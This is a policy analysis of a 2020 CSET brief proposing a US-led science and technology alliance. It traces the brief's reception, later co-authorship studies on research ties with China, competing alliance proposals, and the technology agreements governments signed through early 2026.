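Open science has a drawback for Flagg's purposes because anyone, including China's engineers, can read a published paper. *A New S&T Policy for a New Global Reality*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that policymakers should therefore focus on capturing economic value from new knowledge, wherever it originates. On that view, a country's share of global R&D matters less than its ability to use the results. The article still favours strategic international collaborations, but as a way to gain access to knowledge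 and use it at home.

Alliances have the clearest advantage where governments are the obstacle. Flagg and Harris want governments to remove barriers such as unhelpful export controls. Chivvis and colleagues report that Australia won a partial exemption from American arms-export rules, so more than 70 percent of the defence goods those rules cover no longer need a State Department licence. Companies and scientists could not have arranged that on their own. However, Australia is not one of Flagg's six partners.

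## How the report was received and what followed

Press coverage of the brief seems to have come mainly from Axios, which interviewed Flagg about it in 2020. The article, which CSET reproduces in part, repeats her main numbers. However, it gives 69 percent as the US share of global R&D "during the Cold War", although that estimate is for 1960 alone.

Flagg told Axios more about the purpose of an alliance than she had written in the brief. She wanted the United States to form official partnerships that would set standards for sharing data, transparency, reproducibility and research integrity, because some foreign researchers and programmes had not held to the same values and had put American research at risk. Setting these standards would give a technical alliance a specific first task that doesn't depend on how much each country spends. She also warned against assuming that European countries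 would side with the United States out of tradition. The brief makes roughly that assumption when it calls them "like-minded".

Axios also quoted Caroline Wagner, who studies international scientific collaboration at Ohio State University. Wagner said that projects researchers start themselves, often with money from their own governments, outnumber official projects such as the Human Genome Project and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Common rules on data could still help those researchers, but if Wagner is right, governments can make most collaboration easier or harder but can't direct it.

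The only clear citation of the brief by name is a self-citation, in the reading list of *System Re-engineering*, which Flagg and Harris published three months later. There may be others, since footnotes are hard to search, but similar numbers or arguments elsewhere are not evidence that anyone had read the brief. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), for example, also says that the United States accounted for nearly 70 percent of global R&D in 1960, but credits a different 2020 publication.

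### Flagg's later work

*System Re-engineering* is mostly about domestic American research policy. Flagg and Harris describe a grid of six kinds of actor (the federal government, states and localities, industry, philanthropy, academia and international partners) and four things each can contribute: funding, people, infrastructure, and policy or regulation. They argue that the federal government tends to concentrate on its own funding and rules and neglect the rest of the grid. In 2015, federal agencies paid for less than half of American basic research for the first time since the Second World War.

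Allies have one of the six columns, and the last of the paper's six recommendations calls for "specific collaborative programs" with them in key areas of R&D. Flagg and Harris don't name the areas, the countries or a budget. They are more definite about creating a public system to track research around the world in real time, which would help governments choose partners, and about using federal laboratories as a secure bridge between open university science and sensitive work.

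Flagg published her next study, on how countries' research is connected, with Autumn Toney and Harris in June 2021. They analysed papers in Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, and counted the 27 EU countries as one. About 40 percent of American papers from 2019 had a co-author in another country, up from 20 percent two decades earlier, according to a Chronicle of Higher Education article excerpted by CSET.

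According to CSET's summary, requiring allies to cut research ties with China in key fields could hurt Britain, Canada and Australia far more than the United States or the European Union. These three countries, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes group, had greatly increased their rate of international collaboration over 20 years, while China's had stayed about the same.

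In November, Toney and Flagg (2021) measured this dependence in *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*. They used a larger set of about 42 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and assigned each one to countries by its authors' addresses. Then they removed the papers that researchers in two countries had written together and counted how many each country had left. The table shows some of their results for 2019. The number of papers and one percentage in each row come from their text, and the other percentage follows from totals implied elsewhere in the text.

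| Joint papers removed | Number | Loss to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and China | 18,309 | Australia 15%, China under 1% |
| Canada and the United States | 28,455 | Canada 23%, United States under 4% |
| United States and China | 84,299 | United States about 11%, China 4% |

These losses are upper limits, because a scientist who cannot work with a colleague in Beijing will usually write a different paper instead. China's small losses also depend on the database. The larger collection includes a Chinese database with many papers written only by Chinese authors, so just 7 percent of China's papers there have a foreign co-author, compared with 19 percent in Scopus. If both sources contain about the same number of joint papers, China's loss from a break with the United States would be closer to 11 percent in Scopus, about the same as the American loss.

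Toney and Flagg also expect restrictions on collaboration to cut China's highly cited output significantly. In every country they studied, papers with foreign co-authors were more likely to be among the most-cited tenth in their field and year. For India, 27 percent of papers with foreign co-authors were in that tenth, compared with 11 percent of papers without them. Some of that gap must exist because strong researchers attract foreign partners.

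The 2020 brief counts each partner's R&D on the American side, but the later studies show how much of that research is tied to other countries, including China. Britain has a foreign co-author on 53 percent of its papers, Japan and South Korea on 30 percent and India on 22 percent. In Axios' *A new world order for science*, an article on the June study, Flagg said that decoupling "isn't a choice we make by ourselves" and that it was a difficult one to ask of others. She added that EU countries increasingly saw a third option, choosing neither the United States nor China and building up their own research. France, for instance, works with the United States in space through the European Space Agency and with China on Earth-observing satellites.

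### Other plans for an alliance

Others had proposed something like a technical alliance before Flagg. Former US officials called for a "Tech 10" in 2019. In March 2020, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence, published *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base*, by Kliman, FitzGerald and colleagues. That May, the British government proposed a group of ten democracies, initially to deal with 5G mobile networks.

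CNAS followed this in October with a much more detailed plan, *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), written with research institutes in Berlin and Tokyo after three workshops and a survey. *Common Code* cites an earlier CSET paper on AI alliances but not Flagg's brief, and most of the consulting for it took place between March and June, before or just as hers came out. There is no sign that her brief influenced it. Andrew Imbrie, the first-named author of the AI paper, may have influenced Flagg, who thanks him for comments on her draft.

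*Common Code* answers several questions that Flagg leaves open. The founding members of its proposed alliance would be the United States, five of her six partners (all but India), Australia, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, with the European Union taking part but not voting. There would be no treaty, each country would have one vote, and decisions would need consensus. Rasser and colleagues chose countries with large economies, broad technical ability, liberal democratic values and existing defence and intelligence ties. Flagg's brief has no such criteria for membership. They let in the Netherlands, which a ranking by R&D spending would leave out.

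They considered India but left it for later, citing its tradition of nonalignment and informal conversations in March 2020 that suggested it would not want to be a founding member.

The larger difference is that Flagg starts from R&D spending, while *Common Code* puts joint R&D on its longer-term agenda and makes no specific proposal for it. Its first priorities are supply chains, export controls and other protections for critical technologies, investment in digital infrastructure, and standards. It suggests that members jointly set up chip factories, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion each, and agree on limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

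One reason for the delay is that members would first have to agree on who owns the results. Rasser and colleagues describe three options: publish most findings openly, as CERN does; grant short patents of perhaps five years; or keep ordinary patents but require the owners to license them to firms in other member countries. Of the 48 people who answered that question in the survey, 21 preferred ordinary patents, 13 open science and 4 short patents, while 10 gave another answer, often that they did not know. No option had a majority, even in this small group of people who had chosen to help plan an alliance.

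CSET's *An Alliance-Centered Approach to AI*, from 2020, makes a case similar to Flagg's for alliances in artificial intelligence, but with the narrower aim of stopping China and Russia from using AI to spread surveillance and control of information. It calls alliances a comparative advantage that the United States risks wasting, though it concedes that they bring inefficiencies. It also welcomes the American decision to join the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for cooperation on shared principles.

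Two years later, Jain and Kroenig (2022) again gave priority to joint R&D. Their report for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, was titled *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* and listed joint R&D among the first tasks of a new alliance, along with sharing data and agreeing on regulation. By then governments had set up several smaller groups, which Jain and Kroenig considered valuable but too limited in the countries and technologies they covered.

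### Spending more at home

Others drew a different lesson from the falling US share of global R&D. CNAS (2021) urged Congress to raise federal R&D spending to at least 2 percent of GDP by 2030 and to encourage enough private spending to bring the national total to 4.5 percent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours active innovation policy, gave similar advice in May 2026, calling for more federal research money and larger tax credits for companies.

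To meet the CNAS targets, the federal government would have to triple its R&D spending. The United States was spending about 3 percent of GDP on R&D from all sources, and the federal government paid for roughly a fifth of that. Even then, the effect on the US share of global R&D would be limited. If American R&D had been 50 percent higher in 2018 and other countries' spending had been unchanged, the US share would have been about 36 percent instead of 27.6, still below the 39.8 percent of 2000. Adding the six partners' R&D to the US total gives a combined share of 54 percent on paper, with no new spending.

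But the comparison overstates the benefit of alliances. Extra research in the United States would be new, and companies and agencies there would control it. Counting partners' existing laboratories as allied creates no new knowledge. A government could also do both, expanding research at home and working with allies, as CNAS recommended across its papers.

An article in Issues in Science and Technology takes a position closer to Flagg's, calling the belief that "more domestic R&D is always better" outdated. Simon and Wagner (2025) go further and include China. Their paper for the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, proposes "smart openness", a framework for continued research with China under clear security safeguards. It would build on the science agreement that the US and China revised in 2024. Flagg also opposed a complete break with China, so her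 disagreement with Simon and Wagner is mostly about which partnerships deserve the most effort.

### What governments built

Governments have since signed many technology agreements, but most deal with trade, supply chains or controls and involve little joint research. In 2021 the Biden administration set up the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a partnership with Japan, and a technology working group in the Quad (the US, Japan, Australia and India). Goodman and Roberts (2021), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, report that all three agendas focused heavily on standards, data rules, investment screening and export controls. The partnership with Japan did lead to joint investment in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

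Goodman and Roberts explain that research was harder to combine because scientists already collaborate on basic research and companies compete once a product is near the market. They see the best opportunity between those two stages, where governments could help researchers share data and early results before anyone sets a standard.

The Trade and Technology Council's ministers met six times, the last in Belgium in April 2024, but the council did not become a research alliance. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the United States and the European Union dealt with each other mainly through tariff negotiations. In June 2021 the G7 countries agreed to set up a working group to protect "open and reciprocal research collaboration", as Axios reported. This was close to what Flagg had asked for a year earlier, although there is no evidence that her brief prompted it.

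AUKUS, the defence pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, goes further. Besides nuclear-powered submarines, it covers joint development of military technology, including undersea drones, quantum devices, AI and hypersonic weapons. *Common Code* had predicted that allies would need exemptions from American arms-export rules before they could do such work, and in 2024 the United States granted them to both Australia and Britain. The pact survived a Pentagon review in 2025. AUKUS combines research, but only for defence and with only one of Flagg's six partners.

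The second Trump administration has preferred separate deals. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in September 2025 and others with Japan and South Korea in October. All three promise cooperation on research in fields such as AI and quantum computing. They are not legally binding, and in December 2025 the United States suspended work on the British deal in a dispute over trade.

That same month the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea and Britain signed it, and India joined in February 2026. The signatories therefore include four of Flagg's six partners, but the declaration does not pool their research.
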